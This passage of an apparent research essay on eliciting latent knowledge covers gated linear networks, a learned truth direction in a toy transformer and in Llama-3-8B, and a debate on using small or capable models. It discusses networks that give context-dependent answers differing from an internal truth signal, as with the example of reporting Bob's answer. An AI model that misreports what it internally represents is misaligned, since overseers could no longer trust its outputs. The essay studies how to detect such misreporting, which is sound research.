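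Sharing also lets a gated network apply what it learned in one context to another. Saxe and colleagues built a network with seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, connected through a shared matrix. The task was again to give seven properties for each of four items. They trained each input group with only four of the output groups, yet the network also gave the right properties for pairs of groups it had not been trained on. Every pair uses the shared matrix, so that matrix receives more training than the other matrices and learns faster.

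The main limitation is that Saxe and colleagues supply the gates with the data. These gates specify which pathways are on for each input, so the network doesn't have to infer who is asking.

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) start instead from a ReLU network and look for a gated linear network with the same outputs throughout training. Such a network always exists, because each gate can be on exactly when the matching ReLU unit is on, but it is useful only if a few gating patterns cover all the data. The derivation also assumes that the weights line up with the modes, as they do in silent alignment.

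In the main task, the network receives an item and one of three contexts, and must output the item's properties, some of which depend on the context. The equivalent gated network has four modules. Each context-specific module is on in two of the three contexts and contributes to the properties of all three. Some of these contributions are wrong, and other modules cancel them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat one of these modules as the network's knowledge of a single context.

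A smaller experiment by Jarvis and colleagues shows that linear theory can be unreliable even on tasks that a linear network can solve. They took the four-case task and added a third input that separates the two answers by a margin of 2Δ, so a linear solution exists whenever Δ is above zero. The ReLU network behaved like whichever of two gated networks learned faster, and it used the nonlinear solution when Δ was below about 0.82.

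### A truth direction in a one-layer transformer

In the gated example, t is an input, so the network never has to judge whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) studies a small transformer that does. It reads sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as a person followed by a nationality. In most sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. The sequences are unlabeled, but a model that can tell whether the first attribute is correct can better predict the second.

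Before this model's final normalization, a linear probe can't separate true pairs from false ones, for the same reason that a linear network can't give Bob the opposite answer. The model's activity at that point is the sum of a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. For any two subjects with different attributes, the two correct pairs and the two swapped pairs contain the same subjects and attributes, so a linear probe gives both sets the same total score. It therefore can't score both correct pairs above a cutoff and both swapped pairs below it.

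Normalization, which divides the activity by its length, makes correct and wrong pairs linearly separable. The model learns to subtract the attribute in the input from the one stored for the subject, so their contributions largely cancel when the pair is correct. Suppose they cancel completely for correct pairs and leave four entries of 1 or −1 for wrong ones. Suppose also that every pair has a constant component of 1. The activity then has length 1 for a correct pair and √5 for a wrong one. After division, the constant component is 1 for correct pairs and about 0.45 for wrong ones, so a linear probe can separate them.

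In a version with all the weights trained and 99% of sequences true, the model memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Until then, the model confidently predicted the correct second attribute even in false sequences. Once the direction had formed, the model became less confident after a false first statement. Its output probabilities therefore reveal some of what it has inferred about the first statement.

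Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the activations along the model's truth direction tended to make the correct answer more probable again, which is evidence that the model uses this direction. They don't expect large models to compute the direction the way their toy model does. Their toy data contain only one kind of fact, and an attribute counts as "true" there only if it is the one that usually accompanies its subject.

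### Small models or capable ones

People who work on elicitation disagree about whether to start with models this small. In the thread under the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, one side preferred very capable models, though it didn't dismiss tiny ones. If a method fails to extract something a model definitely knows, the failure can't be explained by the model's ignorance. This side also thought the most dangerous cases would involve definite knowledge.

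Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on how networks learn should put the effects of multiplying layers together ahead of nonlinear activation functions until the limits of this approach are "fully explored". They compare this to physicists treating a cow as a sphere, and argue that simple models already explain several puzzling effects, including the sudden appearance of new abilities during training.

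The approach doesn't explain how a network discovers the functions it learns. In one of the main examples, the task was to learn many parity problems, which involve determining whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. The simple model was given functions that solved these problems and only had to learn how strongly to use each one. After calibration on a single problem, it accurately predicted when a ReLU network would learn the others, but the ReLU network had to discover the parity functions itself. For elicitation, what a network has discovered is more important than when it learned it.

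The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nam and colleagues want to explain training, while the commenters want clear failures of elicitation, which a small model can also provide. In the gated network, we can show algebraically that the hidden layer contains 1.19t whoever is asking. A method that reports Bob's answer as the truth has therefore plainly failed, whether or not anyone would call the network's state knowledge. Purely linear networks need no further exploration of their limits on misreporting that depends on context, since adding up four outputs is enough to prove those limits, so gated networks are a better place to start.
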